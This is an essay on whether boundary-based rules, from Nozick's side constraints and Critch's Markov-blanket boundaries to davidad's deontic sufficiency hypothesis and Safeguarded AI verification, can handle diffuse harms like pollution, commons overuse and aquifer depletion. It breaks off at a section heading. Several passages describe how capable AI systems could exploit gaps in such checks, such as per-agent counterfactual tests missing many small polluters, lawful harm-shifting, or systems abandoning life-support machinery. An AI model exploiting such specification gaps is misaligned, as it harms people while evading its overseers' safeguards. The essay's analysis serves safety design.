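# Harms That Cross No Agent's Boundary: Pollution, Commons and Diffuse Damage

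## What boundary rules forbid, and four harms that test them

A boundary rule forbids an agent to cross another agent's boundary without consent, and permits everything else. The boundary separates an agent from its surroundings. Some writers define it by a person's rights, so that it encloses their body and property. Others define it by causal structure, as whatever keeps the inside of a living system apart from the outside. Law and everyday morality contain many such rules, including those against assault, theft and trespass. Since 2022, several AI safety researchers have proposed similar rules for AI systems far more capable than people.

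People can also harm one another badly without attacking anyone's body or breaking into their house. They can do it through the air, the groundwater under a district's fields, or institutions that everyone relies on and nobody owns. Whether a boundary rule covers these harms depends on where its designers draw the boundary and what they are willing to add to the rule.

### Side constraints and the minimal state

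The older source of the idea is political philosophy. Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), argued that individuals have rights that limit what any person or group may do to them, however good the outcome would be. He called these limits side constraints. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* gives the example of a murderer, W, who is about to kill three people. A bystander, A, can stop him only by killing an innocent fourth person, B. Someone trying to minimise murders would kill B. On Nozick's view A must not, because the right not to be killed limits A's own conduct rather than giving A the goal of minimising the total number of killings.

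Nozick's reason is the separateness of persons. It makes sense for me to accept a painful operation now to avoid worse pain later, because the same person bears the cost and gets the benefit. Utilitarians extend this reasoning to society as a whole. Nozick replied that society is not a larger person who gains overall. B loses his life, other people keep theirs, and nothing compensates B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this argument skips a step. Even if nobody has a duty to sacrifice himself for strangers, it does not follow that whoever imposes the sacrifice wrongs him. Nozick asserted this second claim without quite arguing for it. He also left room for an exception where keeping to the constraint would bring "catastrophic moral horror", which matters if the harm is as large as climate change.

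Nozick's basic rights are negative. They require others to refrain from certain acts, and a person is free to do anything that breaches none of them. People can waive these rights by consent. A boxer who agrees to a match, for example, gives up the right not to have his nose struck while it lasts. Nozick derived the minimal state from these rights. It protects life, liberty, property and contract and does nothing else. It may not redistribute income or protect people from themselves, since Nozick held that people may not do through a state what they may not do to one another directly. Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State*, argues that the derivation fails at every step. That failure would not refute the side constraints, because the anarchists Nozick was trying to answer accept much the same rights and reject the state on that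 basis.

For a shared resource the consequences are severe. An official who wants to ration well water has to show that the heavy user violates somebody's rights, and it is not enough that rationing would leave most people better off. (Nozick did allow some crossings in exchange for compensation, which softens the picture for pollution.)

### Boundaries of living systems

The second source is more recent and has little to do with rights. Andrew Critch's *«Boundaries», Part 1* (2022) uses "boundary" to mean a membrane in a broad sense, a layer that physically or cognitively separates a living system from its environment. His examples are a cell membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard, a computer network's firewall, the lasting separation of two social groups, and a national border. He says he means more than a social norm, and in later work he defines boundaries formally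 using Markov blankets, which are sets of variables that screen a system's inside from its outside.

The list mixes different kinds of boundaries. A cell membrane works whether or not anybody recognises it, while a garden fence keeps out very few people who are determined to get in. One reader objected in the comments that Critch should also explain when to disregard a boundary, since people have drawn many of them arbitrarily.

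Critch wants boundaries because of a gap in the theory of bargaining. When people deal with each other repeatedly, or can make commitments, game theory typically allows an enormous number of stable outcomes and does not tell you which to expect. Bargaining theory picks one out, but to do so the best-known solutions need a disagreement point: the pair of payoffs that the two sides fall back on if talks fail. In the solution that the mathematician John Nash proposed, the parties choose the feasible payoffs u₁ and u₂ that maximise

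(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂),

where d₁ and d₂ are the fallbacks. Suppose an agreement would give two neighbours 10 units to divide, and without one the first neighbour has 4 units at home and the second has nothing. The formula gives them 7 and 3. If the second neighbour can burn down the first one's house before the talks, both fallbacks are zero and the split becomes 5 and 5. The arson, or a believable threat of it, pays.

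So the fallback has to be safe from what happens in the negotiation, and Critch notes that Nash wrote about this limitation in 1953. Standard utility theory can't supply the missing baseline either, because it fixes a person's utilities only up to a change of scale and starting point (x can become ax + b, for any positive a), so no outcome is naturally zero. Critch suggests using boundaries to define the fallback, which for most people is to go home and mind their own business. If a physically strong boundary already separates the parties, each can withdraw behind it and use what it has. If there is none, the fallback depends on whether a social convention protects a boundary. Failing that, it depends on whether the parties would have agreed to respect each other's boundaries before they knew which side they would be on.

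This is a good argument for protecting homes, but I think it also supports protecting more than homes. A house whose well has run dry is a poor place to walk away to, even if nobody has trespassed on the property.

### Why anyone wants such a rule for an AI

An AI system told to bring about the best outcome would have to forecast the consequences of everything it might do and rank them, and nobody has written down that ranking. Alignment researchers sometimes call the ideal ranking coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought longer. A boundary rule is much less demanding because the system, or whoever is checking it, only has to recognise boundary crossings and rule them out. People remain free to settle the rest among themselves.

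The researcher who writes under the name davidad turned this hope into an explicit hypothesis in December 2022. davidad, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, describes a design in which AI systems help people build a formal model of the world, and a checking program then tests a proposed course of action against that model before anything acts on it. The deontic sufficiency hypothesis says that there is some set of features of the model's possible futures which humans can understand, and which makes existential safety highly probable so long as every feature stays near zero. Each feature is a score that runs from minus infinity up to zero, with zero the best. The hypothesis also requires that keeping all of them there is feasible with technology that science can reach. Writing Q for the property that the features jointly express, davidad expects it to sit somewhere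 in a very wide gap:

all principles that human CEV would endorse ⇒ Q ⇒ don't kill everyone.

Q is thus weaker than the whole of human values and stronger than bare survival. *Safety First*, a short post made up mostly of davidad's statements and summaries of them, includes his comparison with hearing: you can be confident that your ears are safe if the sound stays below 80 decibels, and you can check this without understanding music. The protection might be narrow, however. According to the same post, a rule about boundaries would cover deaths from violence and pandemics but probably not from cancer, because a tumour grows inside the patient's own boundary and the AI would have to cross that boundary to intervene.

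The check is simpler because it involves little or no ranking of outcomes, but it still involves forecasting, since the checking program can only find a crossing that the world-model predicts. Davidad expects Q to combine boundaries with many other properties and to guarantee some minimum of good things, such as enough resources for everyone's previous standard of living. In March 2024 he marked the draft as largely outdated by his later programme, Safeguarded AI, so it is best read as the clearest statement of the hypothesis rather than as a current plan. He did endorse *boundaries for formalizing a bare bones morality*, which works out the role of boundaries in his scheme, as a fine picture of his "current best hope for deontic sufficiency".

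In a plan for Critch's company Encultured AI, excerpted in *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*, he and his colleagues suggest that attempts to minimise an AI's side effects can often be restated, more specifically, as attempts to respect boundaries. If that holds for side effects on the air or on public institutions, a boundary rule would cover them without any additional rule.

One reason for doubt comes from a reader of *Safety First*, who argued that the simplicity is worth less than it seems because language models have already been trained on most of what people have written about how to make people happy. The reader's point was that anyone with enough control over an AI to stop it killing everyone could also tell it to avoid whatever its language model predicts we would dislike. The reader conceded that this would probably fail under hard optimisation by a very capable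 system, which is the situation the hypothesis is meant for.

The second doubt comes from a commenter on the compilation, who described AI systems that automate the whole economy, wait until people have forgotten how to run it, and then stop maintaining the machinery that keeps everyone alive. Everyone dies, although the systems have entered nobody's body and taken nobody's goods. The compilation's author replied that stopping would be a kind of theft if the systems had agreed to support people. I think that reply works where there was an agreement, but without one the systems have merely stopped helping, which a purely negative rule doesn't forbid.

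It is also unclear whether the AI should only respect boundaries or also defend them. In one comment recorded in the compilation, davidad's favourite target is to "defend the boundaries of existing sentient beings". An AI with that task might find that crossing one person's boundary would save three others, a trade that Nozick's bystander may not make. The word "existing" also leaves out people who will be born later.

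### Externality, commons and diffuse harm

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision causing it. Economists have found the term hard to define precisely. In the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Externalities and Public Goods*, the economist Sanjay Reddy starts from the definition in an influential textbook by Mas-Colell, Whinston and Green. It covers any direct effect of one agent's actions on another's well-being or production, but excludes effects that work through prices. Under this definition, a new bakery that takes the old one's customers by selling cheaper bread imposes no externality, though the smoke from its oven does. Reddy thinks the exclusion is strained, since price changes can also leave society as a whole worse off when markets are incomplete or some traders know more than others. But a definition that included every uncompensated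 effect would also include the distress of a man who dislikes how his neighbours live.

Whether an effect is an externality also depends on who owns what. In James Meade's example, a beekeeper and an apple grower affect each other's business, and one remedy is to merge the two. The bees behave as before, but a single owner now bears the gains and losses of both businesses. Similarly, what counts as a crossing under a boundary rule depends on where one agent ends and the next begins.

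Reddy adds that firms often create externalities deliberately, by moving dirty production to places too weak to resist it or by lobbying against environmental rules. An AI that may do anything short of crossing a boundary would have a similar incentive to look for lawful ways to push harm onto others, and it might be much better than firms at finding them.

A commons is a shared resource that is hard to keep anyone from using and that use can wear down. A fishery is the usual example. A lighthouse's beam is also hard to withhold from passing ships, but it isn't a commons in this sense, because one ship's use leaves just as much light for the next.

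Diffuse harm is spread so thinly over people, places or time that no single victim or culprit stands out. It is often also what the philosopher Joel Feinberg called accumulative, meaning that many people's actions together injure someone, though no one person's action would have been enough. In *Rights against Polluters*, Kernohan (1995) gives the example of car exhaust, which hurts people when it comes from a whole city's traffic but not from a single car. Kernohan thinks the language of rights works well for a single source of pollution, but argues that the main theories of rights fail when the harm is public and accumulative. According to an argument quoted on Econlib, every drive imposes a tiny expected harm on a huge number of people, including future generations, so no driver could get consent from them all.

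### Four cases

The four cases below are hypothetical, and each is hard for a boundary rule in a different way.

*Soot.* A factory is worth $2 million a year to its customers. Its soot does 50 cents of harm a year to each of a million people, or $500,000 in all. Someone who weighs consequences would let it run, perhaps after making it pay for the harm. If a speck of soot in a lung counts as crossing a boundary, a boundary rule shuts the factory unless all million people consent. If the speck is too small to count, the rule lets the factory run whatever the total harm, as long as each person's share stays below the threshold. It would still allow the factory at $3 of harm per person, when the total of $3 million exceeds the benefit.

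*Atmosphere.* Machinery expands across land that its owners bought fairly, and over decades it makes the air less fit for humans to breathe. No machine enters anybody's property, and nobody notices a change on any particular day. The stakes are very high, but it is difficult to name the act that crossed a boundary, because people draw the air into their own lungs. Nobody has broken a rule against intrusion, and if the rule instead forbids changes inside the body, a violation may be detectable only when the air is already bad.

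*Review queue.* Volunteers can check 100 reports a day of faults in a piece of public software. A thousand software agents each send them 10 lawful reports a day, so 9,900 of the 10,000 go unread, and a report of a serious fault has about one chance in a hundred of being read the day it arrives. Ten agents would have sent only as many reports as the volunteers could check. Nobody has broken into anything, and the queue exists to receive reports, but together the agents have overused a commons, the volunteers' attention.

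This case also bears on how to score an AI's conduct. For an initial period, while the AI builds planetary-scale infrastructure, davidad would score only the difference that its own actions make to the features. That is reasonable for one dominant system, which should not be held responsible for harm it did not cause. It is less reassuring with a thousand systems. If any one agent were removed from the queue, 9,990 reports would still arrive, so each agent makes almost no difference.

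*Depletion.* A policy of cheap pumping empties an aquifer over a century. It also changes where people settle and work, and therefore who meets whom and when they have children. By the time the wells fail, the people living there would never have been born under a policy of conservation. Because the policy also decided who would be born, it seems to leave none of them worse off. This is the non-identity problem. A boundary rule faces a further difficulty, because when the pumps were running none of these people had a body or property whose boundary could be crossed.

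There are five main answers to cases like these. The first protects persons, along with a short list of conditions they need to live. The second treats pollution as a trespass, and the third gives the shared resource a boundary of its own. The fourth divides a safe total into individual allowances, and the fifth judges the effect on the shared resource directly. All five must start from the question of whether each case is a boundary crossing and, if it is not, what should be added to the rule.

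## Protect persons, and add a short list of conditions they need

Davidad would forbid the AI to cross the boundaries of persons and, to cover harms this rule misses, also require it to keep a few features of their surroundings fit to live in. In the exchange *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (Lakin and davidad, 2024), davidad agrees that protecting boundaries won't cover all of safety, and that people would also have to specify clean water, clean air and "a tractably small set of other desiderata". Each of these is a protected condition, a state of the shared environment that the AI must keep within a stated range.

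This approach has a lot in its favor. Human bodies tolerate a fairly narrow range of air, water and temperature conditions, and the range differs little from person to person. Instruments can measure it, and we can specify it without working out what people want from life. In the atmosphere case, a checking program would only have to check whether the plan lets the oxygen level fall too far, without finding a culprit or an act that crossed a boundary.

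The list can stay short only if the boundary part of the rule covers most harms, and how many it covers depends on what counts as crossing a boundary.

### The formal definition of a boundary

Davidad takes the mathematics from Critch's *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022), which treats the world as a Markov chain. Time runs in steps, and the next state of the world depends only on its present state. Each state is a complete description of the world. Critch divides it into an environment E, a boundary B and an inside V (the "viscera"), with no overlap and nothing left over.

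The boundary itself has two parts. The inside mainly controls the active boundary A, which carries the system's actions, as roughly the hands and voice do for a person. The environment mainly controls the passive boundary P, which carries perceptions, as the retina and eardrum do.

With a perfect boundary, the environment can influence the inside only by way of P. Real boundaries leak, and Critch measures the leak with conditional mutual information. I(X; Y | Z) is the number of bits that learning Y would tell you about X if you already knew Z. It is zero when Y adds nothing. He defines infiltration as

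Infil = Aggₜ I( (Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁) ; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ ),

where Agg combines the time steps, for example by averaging them or taking the largest. Exfiltration measures what leaks the other way, from the inside to the world without passing through the system's actions:

Exfil = Aggₜ I( (Pₜ₊₁, Eₜ₊₁) ; Vₜ | Aₜ, Pₜ, Eₜ ).

Mind-reading would be an example of exfiltration. To illustrate infiltration, suppose someone in another room tosses a fair coin at every step. If a lamp shows you the result, your thoughts depend on the coin, but your retina already holds the information, so infiltration is zero. If instead an electrode in your brain fires whenever the coin lands heads, and your senses register nothing, seeing the coin gives an observer one extra bit of information about the next state of your brain, so infiltration is one bit per step.

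Critch's definition of a living system also requires that the inside and the boundary together carry out a decision process that keeps the whole arrangement going. He models this process as a rule that takes V, A and P and gives probabilities for the next V and A, without using E as an input. If such a rule describes the system perfectly, infiltration must be zero. Critch also uses the decision process to account for consent. When two single-celled paramecia open up to exchange DNA, each through its own decision process, he counts this as a crossing but not a violation.

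### Death by bad air, with no infiltration

Oxygen reaches the blood through the lining of the lungs. The environment largely controls how much arrives there, so the oxygen level at the lining naturally belongs in the passive boundary, P. How the body fares at the next step then depends on its present state and on P. An observer who knows both can't predict it any better by also measuring the outside air.

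Infiltration is therefore zero when the air contains the normal 21% oxygen. It is also zero at 10%, which provides about as much oxygen as the air at 5,800 metres and can kill people who have not acclimatised. These deaths involve no boundary crossing, because infiltration measures only the route by which an influence arrives, regardless of whether it is deadly.

By the same reasoning, even a much clearer case, such as a shooting, may not count as a crossing. A bullet touches the skin before it enters the body. If the time steps are short and P contains a full physical description of the skin at that spot, the skin screens off the bullet too. To count the shooting as a crossing, a modeller has to describe the boundary more coarsely, by what it normally carries.

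Critch's framework contains an idea that would cover the bad air. Alongside the decision rule, he defines a situation rule, which predicts the environment and the system's perceptions without using information from inside the system. For that rule to keep working, he says, the environment has to be "sufficiently hospitable", which he compares to an organism having a niche. He adds that survival requires both rules to stay valid. An AI required to preserve everything in the definition would therefore have to take oxygen into account. But it would then have to forecast whether each person will keep functioning, whatever the cause, which is a much bigger job than looking for boundary crossings. Davidad's list is meant to get most of the benefit by naming the important conditions in advance.

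### Davidad's test and his answers

Davidad's own test for a crossing appears in the comments on an essay by Lakin (2024), *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*. He explains there that boundaries divide up a causal model which leaves out most physical detail, and do not divide up physical space. The test then compares two ways of predicting a person. One model lets the environment affect the person's inside only through the usual channels. The other uses the same variables but allows any influence to pass straight across. An act pierces the boundary if it makes the restricted model do worse, relative to the unrestricted one, than it would have done without the act. Davidad states this in words, but it amounts to comparing the gap

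G(act) = Err(restricted model) − Err(best unrestricted model)

with the gap had the act not happened. A crossing is an increase in G.

A commenter asked davidad about seven cases. Talking to someone and distracting them is probably not a crossing, because hearing is a usual channel. Enclosing an occupied house in concrete probably is, since the ordinary model of a person predicts that they can walk out to the street. Adding more concrete around someone already trapped would not count, because it adds no further error to that prediction. Withholding a cure from a dying person is "definitely not" a crossing, because failing to help has no counterfactual impact. Free food is probably fine if the person keeps the usual control over whether to accept it. Profiting from a bad trade that an advertisement led someone into is definitely not a crossing, but showing them the advertisement might be,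 and davidad calls this a weak point of the concept. He suggests extra rules for psychological harm, including one that would forbid autonomous superhuman systems from communicating with humans at all.

The remaining case was destroying all of a person's food sources without touching their body, and davidad's answer was "almost surely not". For this reason, he wrote, an agenda for AI safety needs "a handful of constructive goals" as well as the prohibitions. He named clean water, sustenance and a hospitable atmosphere. His answer about food makes sense under his test, because any decent model of a human being predicts that people without food weaken and die, so the model makes no error when they do.

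Bad air is a less clear case than food. Davidad makes an exception for sounds that cause damage, by which he means internal changes that are "not well-modelled as mental states", and for anything else that exceeds the "operating conditions" of the boundary. Brain cells that die from lack of oxygen seem to count as damage in this sense, and air with 10% oxygen is far outside what lungs normally receive. On this reading, the exception already covers bad air, and listing air separately is only a second safeguard. But his answer about food suggests that the exception does not cover bad air, because starvation also damages tissue.

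The verdict seems to depend on which variables the modeller includes in the boundary. Suppose P contains only what a person perceives. People barely notice a lack of oxygen, so the restricted model keeps predicting normal behaviour while they collapse. The unrestricted model includes the outside air and predicts the collapse, so the gap grows and the bad air counts as a crossing. If P also includes the oxygen level at the lungs, both models predict the collapse, the gap closes, and the same deaths involve no crossing. A better model of human physiology has therefore made the rule more permissive. The operating-conditions clause can block that result only if someone specifies a range for oxygen, and that range is then effectively a protected condition.

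It is also hard to say when the crossing happens. If the range ends at 19% and machinery takes decades to bring the level down from 21%, only the act that finally takes the level below 19% counts as a crossing, and none of the earlier acts do. A participant in the thread raised a version with many polluters, in which one AI adds a little toxic gas to the atmosphere and a billion AIs doing the same make the planet uninhabitable. A test that compares the world with and without one AI's act will show almost no difference for any of the billion.

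### Narrow and wide boundaries

Another commenter expected any definition of a membrane, the word Lakin prefers, to fail in one of two ways. Either it will leave several easily stated ways to torture or destroy someone without piercing the membrane, or similar agents cannot all have such membranes at once. People run into the second problem when they try to avoid the first. In the commenter's deliberately absurd example, someone claims an entire American state as their membrane. They would be safe inside it, but everyone else would have to pierce it all the time. The rule would then depend on implied consent rather than on the membrane.

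If a person's boundary is drawn at the skin, the machinery can ruin the atmosphere without crossing it. Widening the boundary to include the air that the person is going to breathe makes it overlap with everybody else's, so each lit stove crosses the boundaries of the whole neighbourhood. In the comments on the exchange between Lakin and davidad, one reader asked how much of a toxin counts as a violation and whether the carbon dioxide in his own breath was acceptable, and doubted that a single rule could settle such questions. The formula for infiltration does not include a threshold of this kind.

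A participant in Lakin's thread objected that nobody had shown the dilemma to hold for every possible definition, and proposed weighting many nested boundaries, including those of friendships, families and companies, with most of the weight on individual humans. That would soften the conflict between overlapping boundaries, but somebody would have to choose the weights. Another conjecture in the thread, which nobody there proved, supports the commenter. It holds that a rule about the state of the membrane alone, ignoring what is inside, will usually either let an adversary damage the inside or constrain things so tightly that the rule itself does the damage. In his answers to the earlier list of cases, Lakin had leaned towards wider membranes and suggested that they could deal with the food case if they extended to property rights. Another participant replied that the food sources belong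 to a farmer, not to the person who depends on them.

The mathematics of Markov blankets gives no reason to prefer the narrow boundary either. The philosophical paper *How to determine the boundaries of the mind* uses Markov blankets to argue that a mind's boundary is nested, has several scales, and sometimes includes objects in the environment.

Davidad in effect accepts the narrow boundary and uses the list to cover the harms it misses. This makes the dilemma much less damaging than it looks, because preserving the boundary doesn't have to guarantee safety by itself, as long as the gaps are few enough for people to find and name them all. The thread gives little evidence either way about how many gaps there are.

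### Can a Markov blanket pick out a person at all?

The alignment researcher Abram Demski raises a more basic objection in *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* (2023), and credits the argument to Sam Eisenstat. He treats the world as a network of variables joined by arrows of cause and effect. A Markov blanket is a fixed set of those variables that insulates one part of the network from another. A mouse on a grid, for example, can be modeled with a variable for every square at every moment. If the mouse runs in a straight line at a known speed, you can draw a tube around its path. But if it turns left or right depending on a noise, any region that is sure to contain the mouse must include both paths, even though the mouse takes only one. Learning that the mouse went left doesn't help, because a blanket depends on the probabilities in the whole model before anyone learns what happened.

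You could build a higher-level model with a variable for "the mouse", wherever it is, but you would already have to have found the agent to define that variable, so you would not need a blanket to find it.

The researcher John Wentworth replied that the relevant notion of a blanket is broader and includes any random variable that makes the inside and the outside independent, such as the temperature and lighting at the surface of the skin, wherever the skin is. Demski later conceded in a note that his argument had unnecessarily assumed that the blanket must relate neatly to a causal model. But he still objected that Critch wants to tell inputs from outputs, which requires causal direction, and freely chosen variables may not provide it.

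The paper *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, by Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues, makes a related complaint that researchers persistently confuse the blanket as a tool for statistical inference with the blanket as a physical line between an agent and its environment. Demski himself wanted a mathematical definition of "trying not to violate another agent's boundary" and saw no reason in principle why there couldn't be one, according to *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski*. The same post reports that three other alignment researchers disagreed with his criticism.

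Davidad can accept most of this objection. His boundaries already belong to an abstract model, and he told Lakin that he mainly expects people to help decide what kinds of things the model contains, so nobody has to identify persons from physics alone. But the modellers then also decide whether oxygen at the lungs belongs to the passive boundary, and the verdict on the atmosphere case depended on that choice.

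### Drawing up the list

Before a program can check an entry such as "clean air", somebody has to choose the quantity to measure, its permitted range, where and for how long it must stay in that range, and with what probability. If the entry set a minimum only for the worldwide average oxygen level, a plan could meet it and still suffocate the people in one valley. Applying the minimum to every inhabited place would prevent this, but if it covered only ten years, a plan could still spoil the air in the eleventh.

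The drafters must also decide whether each entry is a prohibition or a duty. A prohibition such as "Do not push oxygen below 19%" allows the AI to do nothing while a volcano or another company's machines lower the level. "Keep oxygen above 19%" makes the AI responsible for the level whatever the cause, and may justify a good deal of interference. Davidad's phrase "constructive goals" suggests that he means a duty. A duty suits a single dominant system better than a thousand systems, each of which could leave the job to the others.

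In 2022 he described an AI acting as a night-watchman, with a score set by the worst-off citizen, judged by how far their boundaries are violated and how far they fall short of a baseline of natural resources. This is a sensible way to prevent catastrophes, since no gain to the majority can outweigh one death. But it treats diffuse harm oddly. In the soot case, if nobody suffers anything worse than the 50-cent loss, the score is the same whether the factory harms one person or a million.

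The list as davidad describes it covers the atmosphere well. It also covers the depleted aquifer if its clean water requirement lasts a century, and nobody has to identify the people who will live there. For soot, the result depends on where the drafters set the limit, since everything below it is allowed. The list doesn't cover the review queue, where software agents overwhelm volunteers with lawful reports, because nobody dies when the volunteers can't keep up.

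By the criterion in Davidad's deontic sufficiency hypothesis, the list is complete when satisfying every item, together with the boundary rule, makes existential safety highly probable. The hypothesis doesn't provide a way to tell whether a list meets that criterion. The obvious procedure is to look for futures in which nobody's boundary is crossed and every listed condition holds, but people still die or lose control, and to add a condition for each one found. If the search stops turning up new cases, either the list is complete or the searchers have failed to think of the remaining ones.

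A commenter in Lakin's thread thought this was fatal when a clever AI wants to hurt a particular man, Steve. Bob, who knows Steve, could have an AI create minds that Steve would care about and torture them without telling him, which would leave Steve's membrane intact. One can patch that hole, and if the created minds count as persons, torturing them already violates their own boundaries. But the commenter's larger point was that patching every hole humans can find does little against an attacker who can find others.

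Davidad's design is meant to avoid having such an attacker, since every plan has to pass the checking program. It still has a weaker form of the problem. Even without ill will, an AI working hard towards a goal under limits on air and water has a reason to use up whatever is useful and not on the list, such as sunlight or the insects that pollinate crops. A broader entry, such as "Keep every physical quantity at the Earth's surface within its range over the past century", would leave few gaps but would also forbid many ordinary projects, so whoever drafts the list again has to choose between narrow and wide. Long lists also take more work to check.

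### How harm is specified in Safeguarded AI

Davidad (David Dalrymple) was lead author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), written with Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and others. The paper defines a family of AI designs with three parts. A world model describes how the AI affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines what is acceptable, and a verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The model should cover every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, err toward overestimating those effects. The guarantee is only as good as the model and the specification. If the specification covers oxygen but the model leaves out the process that consumes it, the verifier will approve the plan.

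The programme that tried to build this is Safeguarded AI, funded by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Its original thesis, by Dalrymple (2024), *Safeguarded AI*, gives an example of a formal specification of harm:

P( some person v is harmed if the AI acts, and v is not harmed if the AI does nothing ) < 10⁻⁴.

The comparison holds everything unknown fixed, so chance events turn out the same whether the AI acts or does nothing. This standard is strict in one respect, because it limits the chance that anyone at all is harmed. But the result depends almost entirely on what counts as harm. If a 50-cent loss to soot counts, the factory almost certainly fails, and if it doesn't, the factory passes whether it affects ten people or ten million. The formula doesn't tie harm to boundaries. The thesis leaves the content of specifications to collective deliberation, with people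 auditing every change.

Comparing each system with doing nothing also treats systems one at a time, so it would probably clear every agent in the review queue. Small risks can add up in the same way. If 10,000 systems each carry an independent risk just under the limit, the chance that at least one of them harms somebody is about 63%. A specification for the whole group could forbid such a high combined risk, but then someone would have to divide the permitted risk among the systems.

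In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), davidad explained that general-purpose AI had advanced faster than he expected, so he no longer saw much value in a dedicated team training special systems for the workflow. ARIA cancelled that phase of the programme just before applications closed. Nora Ammann then took over as programme director and davidad became technical advisor, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page.

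The new thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026), moves the £18 million set aside for machine learning into tools for mathematical modelling and proof. It also describes an early international agreement to deploy powerful AI only with such checks in place as less likely than before. The work starts with cybersecurity, and the programme ends in 2027. A specification may still be a limit on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. Who should set specifications is now a separate research question, which includes how groups with different attitudes to risk can deliberate and bargain over what is acceptable, and how to avoid leaving the downsides of AI-driven research as externalities.

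Ammann includes climate, ecology and epidemiology among the possible applications, but only to aid science and decision-making, not to certify autonomous systems. Because the causal structure in these areas is uncertain, verification may have to show that a model is consistent rather than that a result is correct. The list of conditions begins with air, and a guarantee that an AI's plan will keep the atmosphere breathable for a century would require showing correctness in one of the areas where the programme's claims are most cautious.

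Davidad has also moved away from the approach. In April 2026 he announced his turn from formal verification to moral realism. The Cognitive Revolution podcast interview *Alignment with Awakening* describes this turn and reports that he estimates a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe. In *Dialogue: Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?* he says that capable systems could in principle lack moral understanding, but he now thinks that the most efficient way to make them capable in practice involves learning nearly all human concepts, which makes alignment much easier than he had believed. *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions* reports his growing hope that some existing systems are already aligned enough to improve themselves in a good direction.

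If he is right, an AI would know without a list that people need to breathe, and would act accordingly. But that is a claim about how AI systems turn out, and anyone who doubts it still has reason to want the conditions in writing. The published proposals name only a few: air, water, food and a baseline of natural resources.

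## Treat pollution as a trespass

Davidad lists clean air separately because his test for a boundary crossing may not catch bad air. Some libertarian writers on rights think the separate item is unnecessary. They count smoke as a trespass because it is matter that leaves one person's chimney and ends up in other people's lungs or on their washing. Their remedy is to enforce the existing boundary of each person's rights over their body and property.

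### Rothbard's definition of an invasion

In *Law, Property Rights, and Air Pollution*, the economist Murray Rothbard (1982) argued that the law should forbid only physical invasions of another person's body or justly owned property. He warned against replacing "invasion" with the vaguer word "harm". Someone who brings out a better razor blade may ruin the maker of the old one, but he has not touched anything his rival owns. Rothbard concluded that people have a right to the physical integrity of their property but not to its market value, which depends on what others choose to pay.

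But physical entry alone is too broad a test. Radio waves pass through every house, and every human body gives off a little radiation. Rothbard did not want to ban either, so he counted a crossing as an invasion only if it interferes with the owner's use or enjoyment, which he judged by whether people can sense it. Smoke, dust and stenches that people can see, touch or smell are invasions even if the victim shows no damage. A gas that nobody can perceive is lawful, like a radio wave, until someone proves that it does harm. Noise counts only when it is excessive, a standard he admitted was vague.

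He thought people have a right not to have others send pollutants into their air, but that it was senseless to say everyone has a right to clean air. Mount St. Helens had polluted the air when it erupted two years earlier, and nobody had violated anyone's rights.

### Why most polluters would win in court

A polluter who does invade is strictly liable under Rothbard's scheme, even if he took reasonable care. But the victim has to prove the case beyond a reasonable doubt, as in a criminal trial. Civil courts normally find for the side with the stronger evidence, even if only slightly stronger. Rothbard thought a 51% likelihood was scarcely better than chance as a reason for using force against somebody, so he wanted the criminal standard in every case. He thought an unsure court should risk letting an aggressor go rather than risk committing aggression itself against an innocent person.

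The victim must also prove a causal chain as direct as "A hit B", and statistics are not enough. Lung cancer is more common among smokers, but Rothbard denied that this proves causation, since many smokers never get the disease and many patients never smoked. A plaintiff with emphysema would have to prove that the defendant polluted the air in the plaintiff's home, and that this pollution, rather than cigarettes or something else, damaged the plaintiff's lungs.

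Only the person who commits the trespass is liable, so each driver is liable for exhaust fumes and the carmaker is not. If several polluters acted separately, the victims have to show how much of the damage each one caused. Nobody may sue on behalf of people who have not agreed to join the case. Rothbard approved when a court dismissed a suit brought on behalf of the seven million residents of Los Angeles County against 293 companies.

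A polluter can even earn a right to continue. In the Lockean tradition, whoever first puts an unowned resource to use becomes its owner, and Rothbard applied this "homesteading" principle to pollution. An airport surrounded by empty land acquires an easement, a right to go on making as much noise as it has been making. People who later build houses nearby can object only to additional noise. A factory can acquire the same kind of right to emit a certain amount and type of smoke. Rothbard therefore thought the English court was wrong in *Sturges v. Bridgman* (1879), where a physician built a consulting room on his land and then stopped a neighbour from using a mortar and pestle that had been causing vibrations there before the room was built.

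In the soot case, each of a million people loses 50 cents a year. Under these rules, if the soot is visible and the factory did not come first, one resident can shut the factory down by proving that the soot on her windowsill came from it. If the particles are too fine to see, she has to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that this factory's particles cost her 50 cents. Nobody would bring that case for 50 cents, and few would bring it for $3. The distinction is awkward because finer particles tend to travel deeper into the lungs.

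Rothbard accepted that plaintiffs over air pollution "generally will be able to accomplish very little". If it is true that victims can almost never prove which emitter did the damage, he wrote, we have to put up with it. He offered a partial remedy for car exhaust. If all roads were private, neighbours could sue a road's owner for the fumes, and the owner would then set emission rules for the cars. This remedy seems hard to extend to the atmosphere, because Rothbard let landowners own the air above their land only up to the height they effectively use, which leaves most of the sky without an owner.

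Rothbard's rule fails almost completely in the atmosphere case, where machinery slowly makes the air unbreathable. People cannot sense the change, the machines may have homesteaded the right to emit, and nobody can prove harm until it happens. Rothbard also rejected all regulation imposed before an injury, including building codes, because it coerces people who have injured nobody.

That last objection has less force against a program that checks an AI's plans before the AI carries them out. Rothbard put the burden of proof on the accuser to protect innocent people from coercion. Rejecting an AI's plan may cost its owner money, but it punishes no one. The designers could therefore keep Rothbard's idea of physical invasion but require the AI to show that its plan will not put unwanted matter into anyone's body or onto their land, although very few plans would pass that test.

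### If every particle counts

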